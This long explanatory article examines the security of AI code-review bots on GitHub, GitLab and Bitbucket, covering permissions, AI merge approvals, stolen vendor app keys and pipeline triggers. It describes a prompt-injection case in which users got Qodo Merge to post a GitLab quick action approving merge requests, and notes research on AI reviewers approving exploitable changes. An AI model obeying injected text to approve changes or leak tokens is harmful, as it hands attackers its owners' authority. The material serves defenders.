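GitLab has no close equivalent of GitHub's list of app permissions. A reviewer's access depends on its account's role in the project and its token's scope. Greptile, another AI reviewer, requires the Developer role and a token with the `api` scope. That scope allows reading and writing through GitLab's whole API, within the limits of the role, and the Developer role allows pushing code to unprotected branches. Greptile's access on GitLab is therefore closer to CodeRabbit's on GitHub than to Tenki's.

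The lower Reporter role can read a private project's code and comment on merge requests but cannot push. It would be the natural choice for a review bot that only comments, if the vendor supports it.

By default, GitLab protects a new project's main branch, and a user with the Developer role cannot push to it. But the pipeline is defined in an ordinary file in the repository, so anyone who can push to a branch can change the pipeline for that branch. GitLab's closest equivalent to withholding GitHub's Workflows permission is to mark pipeline secrets as protected, so that only jobs on protected branches and tags receive them.

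Bitbucket Cloud has separate scopes for repositories and pull requests. In its traditional scheme for connected apps, however, the write scope for pull requests includes write access to the repository, because merging requires it. Commenting needs only the read scope. A customer who grants a review bot write access to pull requests may therefore also be granting write access to the code. Branch restrictions can limit who may push, merge or rewrite history. As on GitLab, the pipeline is defined in a file that anyone who can push can edit.

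## When the reviewer's approval counts toward a merge

Merge authority is the power to decide whether a proposed change may enter the main version of the code. It is separate from the right to edit code, so a review bot that can't push code may still be able to give the approval that allows a merge. Write access lets a bot push fixes to a branch, but doesn't by itself get them onto a protected main branch.

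A bot's review can count toward a merge in two ways. If the repository requires an approval and counts the bot's, an approving review from the bot meets the requirement. If the repository requires a status check that the bot publishes, a passing result meets that requirement and a failing one blocks the merge. If an administrator requires the bot's check but no approvals, the bot is the only reviewer whose decision affects whether the change can merge.

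Counting AI approvals also weakens branch protection against a stolen token. If a second AI reviewer can give the required approval, the thief with the billing reviewer's token only has to get the back door past a model instead of an employee before using the token to merge it.

### Copilot's approvals

When GitHub reported its 60 million Copilot reviews in March 2026, none of them counted toward a required approval, because Copilot could only comment. That changed on 1 September, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, Copilot can now submit an approval that counts like a colleague's, if administrators allow it. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators control it at three levels:

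| Level | What administrators can choose |
|---|---|
| Enterprise | Keep approvals off everywhere, or let each organisation decide |
| Organisation | Turn approvals on everywhere, on for chosen repositories or off everywhere, or let repository administrators decide |
| Repository | Turn approvals on or off, and choose which file paths Copilot may approve |

Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment doesn't affect the merge, so a team can compare it with its own decisions for a few months before turning approvals on.

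If a developer pushes new commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval. Otherwise an author could get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful one. The developer can ask Copilot for another review, or the repository can be set to have Copilot review new pushes automatically.

GitHub's updates since then have not announced any change to these controls, and its documentation still gives a plain comment as the default. But two of the updates affect how much a Copilot approval matters. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) announced that Copilot now resolves its own comments when it judges that a later commit has addressed them. In repositories that block merging until every comment thread is resolved, Copilot can now meet that requirement for its own threads, as well as approve the change.

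In November, GitHub added an Adaptive setting that lets Copilot choose how thoroughly to review each pull request based on its complexity and risk. The levels run from Lite to Max, which uses eight review agents (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). Administrators can set a maximum level, but GitHub's announcement mentions no minimum. With Adaptive and approvals both on, Copilot decides how thoroughly to review a change and whether to approve it. If it mistakes a risky change for a routine one, the change gets a quick review and possibly an approval.

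Approvals also make it riskier for Copilot to load its instructions from the branch under review. A pull request's author may now be able to use those instructions to get an approval, as well as to suppress comments. The file-path limits are in the repository's settings, where the author can't change them. A company that turns approvals on should use those limits to stop Copilot from approving changes to agent instruction files, so that a person has to approve them.

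For the most sensitive code, a company can require approval from a particular team. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files. Copilot isn't on the security team, so its approval should not satisfy such a rule.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic launched a similar feature, Claude Approvals, on 23 November. According to Cornelißen (2026), it is one of three agents sold together in *Claude Ship*. One reviews the code, another fixes failing checks and pushes commits in response to review comments, and Claude Approvals works out who still has to approve the change and can also approve it itself.

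Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that the approval rules are in a policy file in the repository. The file can require two people to approve changes to billing code, but only one for test data once Anthropic's code review has passed. Claude reads the policy from the default branch, so authors can't use a pull request to loosen the rules that apply to it. If several rules match a change, the strictest applies.

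Turning the feature on takes less authority than at GitHub. Once the basic setup is in place, anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch can turn it on, although an owner of the company's Claude account can turn it off everywhere. Reviewers should therefore treat that file as a grant of permission, even though it looks like an ordinary change.

Anthropic warns that a pull request can merge when nobody except its author has looked at it, and lists ways this can happen:

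- The company has not made the Claude Approvals check a required one, so the check reports a missing approval without blocking the merge.
- The policy requires one person, and the author counts as that person.
- The policy requires nobody, and a bot wrote the change.
- GitHub requires one approval, and Claude supplies it.
- Claude approves a change that has had no review at all, because a rule that lets it approve does not start a code review.

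A customer can close the last gap by letting Claude approve only after the code review passes. The other gaps depend on how the policy interacts with GitHub's own rules, so an administrator has to read both.

A policy can also use a classifier, in which a model answers a question such as how risky a change is. Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, supports the idea of the product but objects that its permissive starter policy leaves the files that steer AI agents unprotected. Mawer would let classifiers add reviewers but never remove them. This is a good rule because the change still needs the usual number of human reviewers even if the classifier makes a mistake or an attacker fools it.

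### The comment that GitLab ran as a command

A review bot can also have merge authority that nobody meant to give it. GitLab lets users type commands called quick actions into a comment, including one that approves a merge request, and carries them out with the rights of whoever posted the comment.

Amiet found that users could approve merge requests they had no permission to approve by exploiting the open-source reviewer Qodo Merge. Through prompt injection, someone with few permissions could get the model to include a GitLab quick action in its answer. Qodo Merge posted the answer as a comment, and GitLab ran the command with the bot's rights. The flaw still worked when Amiet first wrote about it in August 2024, but Qodo had fixed it by October 2025.

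The trust boundary failed between the model's answer and GitLab's command system. Qodo Merge treated the answer as text for people to read, but GitLab also treated it as input from an authorised user. Someone who considered only the bot's intended function, writing comments, would have missed this risk.

A vendor can prevent this by removing any text that GitLab would run as a quick action from the model's answer before posting it. The customer can limit the damage by giving the bot's account a role that cannot approve merge requests, because a quick action runs with the permissions of the account that posts it.

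### Why the author shouldn't be the reviewer

Companies require an approval largely to enforce separation of duties, the rule that nobody should be able to complete a sensitive action alone. Accountants apply the same idea when one employee enters a payment and another releases it. For code, the argument rests on four premises:

- An author can make a mistake without noticing it, act in bad faith or lose control of their account.
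- Another party who examines the change will catch some of the resulting problems.
- The reviewer does not share the author's blind spots or motives.
- The author cannot produce or control the reviewer's approval.

If all of these are true, a harmful change usually reaches the main branch only when two separate parties fail or work together.

Both human and AI authors can go wrong, and prompt injection can turn a well-behaved agent against its owner. AI reviewers catch real problems, although they miss many. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers approved changes that were still exploitable in 33 of 159 cases with Claude Sonnet 5 and 25 of 159 with GPT-5.5. Five added checks together caught all 33 of the Claude Sonnet 5 cases, but three of those were caught only by a check that started from a working exploit.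 Human reviewers miss flaws too, and the case for review only requires that a reviewer catch some. The harder questions are whether an AI reviewer is independent of the author and who controls the reviewer.

A required approval also determines who is responsible for the merge. In *AI 可以核准 PR 了，先別急著把它算進 Required Approval*, a post on a Taiwanese developer forum, ryanvale (2026) points out that after a failure people ask what evidence the reviewers saw and who decided to let the change in. Copilot can find problems and its approval can allow the merge, but it can't be held responsible for accepting the risk. If its approval is the only one, that responsibility falls on the author, or on the administrator who enabled Copilot's approvals and has probably never seen the change.

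### When one vendor's AI writes and reviews the code

GitHub sells a coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, and a code reviewer. It now gives the agent's pull requests a full Copilot review, whereas its automatic reviews of them used to be more limited. When Copilot approvals are turned on, one company's products can both write a change and give the approval it needs to merge.

An author and a reviewer built on the same model are likely to share some blind spots, because a model that misses a dangerous pattern while writing code may also miss it while reviewing. GitHub's own tests suggest that mixing models helps. It raised the share of critical bugs that Copilot's reviewers caught from 61.3% to 66.2% at a budget of $3, according to 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*. The mixed group still missed about a third of the critical bugs.

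A customer who buys an AI author and reviewer from the same vendor can't count on them using different models. Copilot's default review already combines several models, so the two products don't have to rely on a single one, but GitHub says Copilot can switch to another model when its preferred one is unavailable.

Even if the coding agent and the reviewer use different models, they can make the same mistake because both may load the same instruction files. If one of those files wrongly states that another service checks all user input, the coding agent may leave out a check and the reviewer may accept its absence. Switching to another vendor's reviewer doesn't necessarily prevent this, because Copilot also reads instruction files written for Claude and Gemini. Using a different vendor would help against an intruder in one vendor's systems, who might otherwise control both the agent that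 writes the code and the one that approves it.

The developer who assigned the work may also influence both agents. They tell the coding agent what to write, and if they can push to its branch, they can edit the instructions that Copilot loads for the review. A dishonest developer could therefore get a change written and approved without another person seeing it.

A review by the same vendor's AI is still useful because a fresh look at the finished code can catch mistakes the author made. But it does not satisfy the assumptions about independence and control well enough to be the only approval. Someone other than the developer who assigned the work should also approve the change.

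### Teams of one or two

A developer working alone can't separate duties between people. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so a solo developer whose repository requires an approval can't merge without bypassing the rule. An approval from Copilot would satisfy the rule, and the review might catch a mistake that the developer missed.

On a project with one developer, requiring an AI reviewer's approval would not protect the project from the developer's own account. The developer is also the administrator, so the developer, or anyone who steals the account, can turn approvals on, rewrite the reviewer's instructions or remove the branch protection. The AI approval is a check for errors, much like an automated test, and a customer or auditor should not accept it as separation of duties.

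If an AI agent writes the code, a solo developer can do better by reviewing it personally than by letting an AI approve it. The reviewer is then different from the author and can take responsibility for the result, which is the only independent check a solo developer can have.

With two developers, the change is easier to overlook. As ryanvale observes, a rule requiring one approval used to mean that the other developer had looked at the code. Once an AI's approval counts, a pull request may satisfy the same rule without the other developer looking at it.

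The team could raise the requirement to two approvals, so that both Copilot and the other developer have to approve a change. But if Copilot doesn't approve a sound change, nobody is left to give the second approval, and the developers have to bypass their own rule. If they also turn on Claude's approvals, the two AI products could meet the requirement without a person's approval. Requiring approval from a named team of people avoids both problems.

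### Changes that nobody really reads

Defenders of AI approvals can argue that an AI that reads every line would improve on actual human review, in which a busy colleague may click "approve" after a glance. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains why cursory review is a growing problem. Review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, but agents now produce code far faster than anyone can read it.

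A careless approval looks the same on GitHub as a careful one, so it is hard to measure how many changes get only a glance. The survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) suggests that many reviewers still take care. Of 200 respondents, 125 described checking AI-written changes more deeply, for example by running them or inspecting the tests. Only 18 described using AI to help with a first pass. These are self-reports, though, and few people would volunteer that they approve code unread.

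Even if careless approval is common, that is mainly a reason to use AI reviewers, which a team can do without counting their approvals. The comments would be just as useful. In March, GitHub reported that Copilot left no comments in 29% of its reviews. Those reviews could not count toward a merge then, but with approvals enabled, a review that finds nothing may be all a change needs to merge.

A better argument for counting AI approvals is that people have limited time to read code, and each routine change they have to approve leaves less of it for risky ones. If Copilot approves corrections to the user manual, the security team can spend longer on the login code. This works only if the changes left to the AI are low-risk, which you can't always tell from the file path. Agent instruction files such as AGENTS.md are written in the same format as most documentation, so a rule that lets Copilot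 approve all documentation may cover them too. Test scripts carry a similar risk, because the pipeline runs them. A team could start by letting the AI approve only a folder of user documentation that no agent loads as instructions and no pipeline job executes.

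## The vendor's app key and the CodeRabbit and Qodo flaws

Customers set or accept limits such as app permissions and branch protection on their own accounts, but they cannot see or replace a review app's private key. The vendor that hosts the app holds this key, which gives the vendor access to every account that has installed the app. In January 2025 a security researcher extracted CodeRabbit's key from its production server. Later that year the same researcher ran code on the production server behind Qodo's review app.

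### How one key opens every installation

A vendor that registers a GitHub App generates a pair of matching keys. GitHub stores the public one, and the vendor downloads the private one. Whenever the vendor needs access to a customer's code, its server goes through the same exchange:

1. The server writes a short request that names the app and an expiry time, and signs it with the private key. This signed request is a JSON Web Token, or JWT.
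2. It sends the signed request to GitHub with the ID number of the customer's installation.
3. GitHub checks the signature against the public key and returns an installation token.
4. The server uses that token to clone the repository and post comments.

The customer agrees to this once, when installing the app, and takes no further part. The signed request identifies only the app, so the same key works for every customer and only the ID number changes. A thief could easily find that number because, as Amiet points out, someone with the private key can look up an installation from the name of the company or user.

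By default, the token covers every repository and permission that the customer granted. GitHub lets the vendor request a narrower token by naming up to 500 repositories or a shorter list of permissions. This limits what someone who steals the token can do, but someone who steals the key can still request a token that covers everything the customer granted.

| Credential | How long it lasts | What a thief can reach |
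|---|---|---|
| Installation token | One hour | The part of one installation that the token covers |
| Signed request | At most ten minutes | Any installation, by exchanging the request for tokens |
| App private key | Until the vendor deletes it | Any installation, as often as the thief likes |

An installation token lasts an hour. Amiet's article gives the lifetime as ten minutes, but GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)* lists that as the limit for the signed request. Someone who steals only a token may therefore have an hour to use it, which is enough to clone a lot of code.

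The one-hour limit on tokens helps when a token ends up in a log that nobody reads until the next day. It doesn't help against a stolen app key, because GitHub app keys don't expire. The thief can use the key to sign requests for new tokens until the vendor deletes it. A vendor that doesn't know about the theft has no particular reason to delete the key unless it replaces its keys on a schedule.

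The harm an intruder can do depends partly on where the vendor keeps the key. GitHub recommends a key vault, which signs requests on the app's behalf and never releases the key. An intruder on the vendor's server could still have the vault sign requests, but only until the vendor shut them out. Storing the key in an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts, is weaker because an intruder who reads the key there can copy it and use it from anywhere.

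In *Protect your GitHub App private keys with Azure Key Vault*, Wilcox (2026) describes using the vault method for many of Microsoft's own apps. Wilcox writes that many teams still load the key directly, partly because tutorials show the simplest way to get an app working. GitHub's installation screen doesn't show which method a vendor uses, so customers have to ask.

### The CodeRabbit flaw

Amiet, who works for Kudelski Security, signed up for a free CodeRabbit trial, connected a new private repository and opened a pull request. CodeRabbit ran code checkers on it, including RuboCop, a Ruby tool that can load extra code from the project it is checking. CodeRabbit had a sandbox for such tools, but RuboCop was running outside it, so code from the pull request ran on CodeRabbit's production server.

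The server's environment variables contained the app's private key, along with keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a GitLab token, and the address and password of a company database.

The trust boundary between a customer's files and the vendor's server failed. Prompt injection played no part, so a model that resisted every hostile instruction would have made no difference. CodeRabbit's model posted a comment warning of a critical security risk in the pull request, but the checker had run the code anyway.

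The attack started from the attacker's own trial account and exposed a key that worked for every other customer's account, so a customer could not have prevented it by keeping strangers out of its repositories.

CodeRabbit's app had more than 80,000 installations when Amiet published, and the company's website advertised one million repositories in review. The GitHub app's key probably gave write access to fewer repositories than the one million in Amiet's headline. Amiet acknowledges that this total probably includes repositories on GitLab and other hosts, where the key does not work.

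Amiet tested the key on only a couple of installations to avoid disrupting the service. Amiet also used the key to list CodeRabbit's own private repositories, which it could access because the company reviews its code with its own product.

CodeRabbit reacted quickly. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) gives this sequence for 24 January, the day of Amiet's report:

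- Within one hour, staff confirmed the flaw and turned RuboCop off.
- Within three hours, they replaced the exposed keys and passwords.
- Within twelve hours, they moved RuboCop into the sandbox.

In Amiet's timeline, CodeRabbit confirmed the fix on 30 January, which is consistent with a repair on the first day. Both accounts appeared on 19 August 2025, almost seven months later.

CodeRabbit headed its statement "No customer data was accessed", but in the body it claimed only that its investigation had found no evidence of access, which is probably as much as any company could know. A thief who had copied the key would have used it with GitHub directly, so CodeRabbit's server logs might contain no trace of this. CodeRabbit didn't say in the statement which records it checked or how long RuboCop had been outside the sandbox. Whether the headline is accurate may also depend on what counts as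 customer data, since Amiet's test on those installations could have revealed the names of their repositories.

CodeRabbit has since changed its design. According to its *Our security posture* (2025), a separate service now issues the sandbox a token for a single repository, and the sandbox holds no other credentials. Automatic checks stop the company from deploying a tool outside the sandbox. Repeating Amiet's attack on this design would yield only a token for the repository the attacker had just connected.

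This is a large improvement, but the vendor still has to keep the app key somewhere. An attacker who got into the service that issues tokens could probably reach every customer. Such an attack would do more harm than one in 2025 to customers who have since let the app edit workflow files.

### The Qodo Merge Pro flaws

Qodo Merge Pro, the hosted version of Qodo's reviewer, had more than 15,000 installations when Amiet described its flaws in January 2026. Users could change some of the reviewer's settings through comments or a file in the repository. The software library that handled those settings could also evaluate expressions inside them, so a value that looked like text could trigger an action on the server.

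Qodo took several attempts to fix a flaw in Qodo Merge, the open-source version of its reviewer. A hostile comment could make the reviewer send its GitHub token, which had write access, to an outside server. Qodo first blocked comments from changing a list of settings, but Amiet got the same result without using any of them. Qodo added another setting to the list, and Amiet got around that as well. Each fix blocked the example Qodo had seen, but the library still evaluated expressions.

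In April 2025, Amiet found that Qodo's hosted version would reveal its environment variables in a comment. These included a key with full administrator rights to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Qodo pushed a fix the next day and eventually turned off expression evaluation altogether.

That removed the cause of those leaks, but the same library could also load program files. In September, Amiet combined this with a newer Qodo feature to run code on the production server. The server's environment contained the same AWS key as in April. Qodo had not replaced it, and it still had administrator rights.

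Fixing a flaw doesn't disable a key that someone has already copied. If a criminal had found the April flaw before Amiet did, the key would have kept working for months after the fix. Attackers have since exploited a similar lapse elsewhere. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reported in October that someone used an unrevoked master key to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious software package.

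After the September report, Qodo told Amiet that the AWS key belonged to a development environment with no customer data. Amiet replied with a list of servers and stored secrets that the key could reach, some with "prod" in their names. Qodo answered that those were misnamed. Outsiders can't tell whether Qodo is right, but even if it is, its production server held an administrator key to a different environment, which suggests that the two were not well separated.

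Amiet argues that the dispute hardly matters, because control of the production server was enough to read and change customers' code. This is very likely true, since the server needed that access to do its job. But Amiet's article does not describe using the server to obtain a customer's token, whereas Amiet had CodeRabbit's app key and tested it. The evidence that an attacker could reach every customer's code is therefore stronger for CodeRabbit, even though Qodo handled its exposed key worse.

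Qodo's undated post *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* confirms a flaw that could let an attacker run code. It also acknowledges that a researcher, whom it doesn't name, accessed sensitive credentials. Qodo found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw or accessed customer data. It replaced credentials and hired an outside security firm to check the repairs. In a later post, Qodo described several reports from outside researchers and said it planned to hire full-time application security staff in 2026.

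Both companies were lucky that Amiet found the flaws, because Amiet did not break either product for profit. Amiet did not fully fix either product, but by October 2025 Qodo had fixed all the flaws that Amiet describes.

### Calculating the blast radius

The blast radius of a credential is everything that someone could read or change by misusing it. For a vendor's app key, it includes every customer. A single customer can do little about the total, but it can limit its own share by choosing which repositories the app can access and whether the app can write to their contents.

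Suppose a company has 120 private repositories and wants AI reviews on 15 of them. Old commits in 18 of the 120 contain keys that still work, and three of those 18 are among the 15. In 60 repositories, including 10 of the 15, the pipeline runs on every branch and supplies secrets to its jobs. If someone steals the vendor's app key, the company's exposure is as follows:

| Access granted to the app | Repositories a thief can read | Those with working keys in old commits | Repositories a thief can change | Pipelines that could leak secrets |
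|---|---|---|---|---|
| All repositories, write | 120 | 18 | 120 | 60 |
| All repositories, read | 120 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Selected repositories, write | 15 | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Selected repositories, read | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting repositories reduces the exposed code by seven-eighths, and the company loses nothing because it didn't want reviews on the other 105. The reduction also grows over time, because an app installed on all repositories gets access to each new one the company creates.

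The two middle rows are harder to compare. A company that ships software to other businesses may prefer read access to everything over write access to 15 repositories, because a back door in its product would harm its customers too. A company whose code contains valuable trading methods might prefer the opposite. Most companies don't have to choose, since they can use the option in the last row if they only want comments and can find a vendor that doesn't request write access.

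These counts treat all repositories as equal, which makes the selected settings look safer than they are. A company usually wants reviews on its most important code, so the 15 selected repositories may matter more than the other 105 combined. The zeros also understate the risk a little, because they cover only what the thief could do with the app's own permissions, and one of the three working keys might give access to a production system.

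An attack on 5 December 2026 shows how much write access matters. Someone used two automation accounts at HashiCorp, which makes software for managing cloud systems, to push hostile code to 12 of its repositories in about six hours. Singh (2026) traced the attack through GitHub's logs in *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories*. Secrets from four repositories reached the attacker's servers. In a fifth, the attacker's jobs packed release and signing credentials into files for download.

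Nobody merged any of the code, and no main branch changed. The two accounts had write access, so the attacker could start the pipelines by pushing a new branch. In two repositories the attacker didn't add a workflow file, but put the hostile code in a test that an existing job would run. The accounts belonged to release and documentation tools, not AI reviewers, but a review bot with the same access could do the same damage. Neither account could have pushed anything if it had only had read access to contents.

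The customer's installation settings matter less when an attacker gets a credential narrower than the app key. An attacker who breaks into a sandbox holding a token for one repository can reach only that repository, for up to an hour, whether the company installed the app on 15 repositories or 120. A company needs both the sandbox, which limits this kind of theft, and the installation settings, which limit the damage from a stolen app key.

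### Are a certificate and a sandbox enough?

Vendors often answer questions about these risks by citing their audits and how they isolate reviews. CodeRabbit says it runs every review in a new sandbox and has a yearly SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside auditor reports on whether a company followed its stated security controls over a period of months. A buyer might reasonably conclude that broad access is safe because professionals have checked the vendor.

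The sandbox part of this argument is strong against attacks that arrive through a pull request, but only if every tool runs inside the sandbox, and RuboCop did not. CodeRabbit's automatic checks are a better safeguard against tools running outside it than a policy that engineers have to remember. An intruder in the sandbox would find nothing of value from other customers, but would find a copy of the code under review and a token for its repository. The customer who owns these would probably consider them valuable, although CodeRabbit claims an intruder would find nothing of value.

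Attackers can also get in without a pull request. In May 2026, an attacker got into GitHub through an employee's device, where a malicious code-editor extension collected access tokens, so a review sandbox could not have helped. According to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*, the attacker then cloned about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. GitHub replaced critical secrets on the day it detected the breach, and GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) told customers who run its server software to act immediately because it was replacing a signing key.

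An audit has a broader scope, since it can include employees' devices and the handling of keys. But the auditor tests whether the company's controls worked in the cases examined and can easily miss one misplaced tool among dozens, so a certificate isn't evidence that no such mistake exists. CodeRabbit's 2025 statement mentions its commitment to SOC 2 Type 2 but not whether it had a report that January, so the flaw doesn't prove that an auditor overlooked it.

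An audit report is still worth reading, because a buyer can learn from it whether the vendor replaces its keys on a schedule and who can reach the systems that hold them. A vendor with both an audit and a sandbox is a better choice than one with neither, but these safeguards don't reduce the damage a stolen app key could do to the customer. If the app has write access to 120 repositories, anyone who steals the key has that access too.

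### Has anyone attacked customers this way?

As of early December 2026, no AI review vendor appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker reached customers' code through its review app this year. GitHub, which sells an AI reviewer, had a serious breach, but it did not happen through the reviewer, and the stolen repositories were GitHub's own.

Similar companies have had such breaches, so the lack of a confirmed case is little reassurance. In 2020 attackers compromised the GitHub App of DeepSource, which sells automated code analysis. SecurityWeek reported that the incident did not result from a flaw in DeepSource's application and that the company began working toward a SOC 2 Type 2 report afterwards. In 2024 a breach at Mintlify, which sells AI-powered documentation tools, exposed the GitHub tokens of 91 customers, according to SC Media's *Mintlify breach leaks customer GitHub tokens*.

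In the best-documented case, an attacker got into a database at the cloud hosting company Heroku on 7 April 2022 and downloaded the GitHub tokens stored there for customers (Heroku, *April 2022 Incident Review*). The next day the attacker began listing the repositories the tokens could reach, and later cloned private ones belonging to a small number of customers. GitHub spotted the problem on 12 April and told Heroku on the 13th. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022), which also covers tokens issued to the pipeline service Travis CI, concluded that the attacks were highly targeted.

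Amiet said a patient attacker could have used much the same method at CodeRabbit, listing the available repositories, picking the most valuable and attacking those. The Heroku attacker needed only one day to start, so a vendor that replaces its keys within three hours of a warning can still be too late if the warning comes after five days.

Attackers remain interested in companies that, like AI review vendors, hold credentials for many customers. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November on breaches at three such companies, which provide services to software developers. None of the three is known for selling an AI reviewer.

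### Running the reviewer yourself

A company can avoid the shared key by running the review software on its own machines and registering its own GitHub App. The company then holds the app's private key, which gives access only to its own installation. An attacker who breaks into the vendor gets no working credentials for the company's repositories, and a stranger can't reach the company's review server by signing up for a free trial.

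The company can also put the key in a sign-only vault and limit each token to one repository, rather than trusting a vendor to do so. But this takes work, and Wilcox's complaint about teams that load their keys directly applies to internal apps as much as to vendors' products. The company would also have to build its own sandbox for the code checkers, which is the part CodeRabbit got wrong.

Self-hosting doesn't remove flaws from the software, and it can delay fixes. Qodo fixed the April 2025 flaw in its hosted service the day after Amiet reported it, but didn't release the fix for the open-source version until 17 May, at least two weeks later. Companies that ran the software themselves then had to install the update. The earlier flaw that leaked a GitHub token affected companies that ran Qodo Merge in their own pipelines, and it was still unfixed when Amiet first published it in August 2024.

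Open-source projects can also change hands. Qodo now describes the project, which it calls PR Agent, as "previously maintained by Qodo". A company that relies on such a project should find out who will fix future flaws and how it will hear about them.

Self-hosting also doesn't protect against the theft of other credentials. In November 2026 an attacker with a stolen credential changed the pipelines of three repositories at Todoist, a task-list app, then downloaded data from about three million accounts. *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Todoist's AI reviewer, which the company had built itself, treated the attacker's pull requests as ordinary work. The attacker did not get in through the reviewer.

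Self-hosting is most worthwhile for a company that has security staff and needs a reviewer with broad access, for instance to commit fixes across many repositories. A company with five developers and nobody to install updates is probably safer with a hosted reviewer that has read access to a few selected repositories. Someone who stole the vendor's key could still read those repositories, but could not change their code or read the company's other repositories.

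## Untrusted pull requests and trusted credentials in the pipeline

A company that runs an AI reviewer as a job in its own pipeline can avoid the vendor's shared app key. But the job's runner may hold the company's own credentials, and the job reads text that outsiders wrote. GitHub has long limited which code such a job runs and which credentials it gets. Those limits depend on text being harmless until a program executes it, which is no longer true when a language model reads the text and can act on it.

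### The job token

GitHub creates a new job token for every pipeline job. The token works for the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job ends. The company can choose the token's default permissions, and the workflow file can raise or lower them for all jobs or a single one. GitHub recommends granting the least access a job needs, and lists the token's actual permissions near the start of each job's log.

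If the company's default permissions for the job token are broad and the workflow file doesn't restrict them, a review bot that only needs to comment can also push code.

A stolen job token is much less useful to an attacker than a stolen app key, because it covers one repository for the length of one job. The pipeline secrets on the same runner can be more useful, because a key for publishing packages or managing cloud servers may work for months.

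An agent that can read files may find the token even if the workflow doesn't pass it to the agent. Most jobs begin with a checkout step, which uses the token to copy the repository onto the runner. By default, this step also saves the token on disk so that later steps can use Git. Isbarov and colleagues used this saved token in several of their attacks.

### Two triggers for a pull request

A workflow file names the events that start it. GitHub offers two main triggers for pull requests, with confusingly similar names.

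When a `pull_request` event triggers a workflow, GitHub takes the workflow file from the merge commit, which combines the proposed changes with the target branch. A stranger who opens a pull request from a fork can therefore rewrite the job. GitHub can allow this because it gives the job only a read-only token and no other secrets. It may also hold the job until a maintainer approves the run.

Under `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the repository's default branch. The checkout step also copies that branch unless the workflow specifies another ref. Because only the owner's code runs by default, GitHub gives the job access to secrets and a token with write access. Owners use this trigger to label strangers' pull requests or post test results on them.

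| | `pull_request` from a fork | `pull_request` from a branch in the same repository | `pull_request_target` from a fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | From the pull request | From the pull request | From the default branch |
| Code copied by default | From the pull request | From the pull request | From the default branch |
| Job token | Read-only | As the company has set it | Can write, unless the company narrows it |
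| Pipeline secrets | None | Available | Available |

The middle column probably describes most pull requests in private repositories, because employees usually work on branches instead of forks. GitHub doesn't apply its fork restrictions to pull requests from branches, since anyone who can create a branch already has write access.

`pull_request_target` becomes dangerous when an owner changes its defaults. Suppose a project's tests need a password for a private package store, so the owner uses `pull_request_target` to get the password and sets the checkout step to copy the fork's code. Copying the code does no harm by itself, but the next step runs the project's tests. If whoever opened the pull request has changed the test script, it runs with the owner's credentials. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* calls this a "pwn request" and says it has caused several supply-chain compromises.

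GitHub has closed some of the gaps. Since December 2025, it has always taken the workflow file for `pull_request_target` from the default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Before that, an attacker could open a pull request against an old branch that still had a vulnerable workflow.

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of the checkout step that blocks copying a fork's pull request under `pull_request_target`, and it planned to add the same block to older supported versions in July. Workflows pinned to an exact older version keep the old behaviour until someone updates them. The change also doesn't stop a workflow from fetching the fork's code with an ordinary Git command, and it doesn't cover workflows triggered by issue comments, which can also have access to secrets.

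GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced a broader measure, a block on the trigger in public repositories unless the owner has explicitly allowed it. The block does not cover private repositories, so a company that wants the same protection for its private code has to write its own policy, using controls that GitHub (2026) introduced in June. These let administrators restrict which events can start workflows and who can trigger them. According to an older edition of GitHub's *automatic token authentication*, owners of private repositories can also decide whether pull requests from forks run workflows at all and what the job token may do.

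### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone else tricks into using that authority on their behalf. For example, a print service might be able to read every file on an office server and print whichever file a user names. A clerk who can't open the payroll file asks the service to print it. The server should check whether the clerk is allowed to read the file, but it checks only the service's permissions, so the clerk gets a printout of everyone's salary.

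An AI reviewer can become a confused deputy when it reads an outsider's text. In the GitLab flaw in Qodo Merge, a user with fewer permissions than the bot could get it to write a command, which GitLab then ran with the bot's permissions.

Misleading the reviewer differs from stealing its credential, because the attacker doesn't need to hold the token and can do only what the reviewer's tools allow. But replacing the token doesn't help, because the next job gets a new one and reads the same kind of text. The misuse is also harder to notice, because the source host's logs show the reviewer acting under its own name. An attacker who gets the reviewer to print its token in a public comment can then steal the credential too.

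Script injection, an older problem in pipelines, happens when a workflow inserts outside text, such as a pull request's title, directly into a command. If the title contains valid code, the runner executes part of it. Developers can reliably prevent this by storing the title in a variable and making the command treat it only as data. Text aimed at a model doesn't have to be valid code, and developers have no equally reliable way to make the model treat it only as data.

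### Acting on outside text without running outside code

The traditional advice for pipelines amounts to not running outside code with secrets. GitHub offers two triggers that follow this advice, `pull_request`, which runs a stranger's code without secrets, and `pull_request_target`, which runs the owner's code with them.

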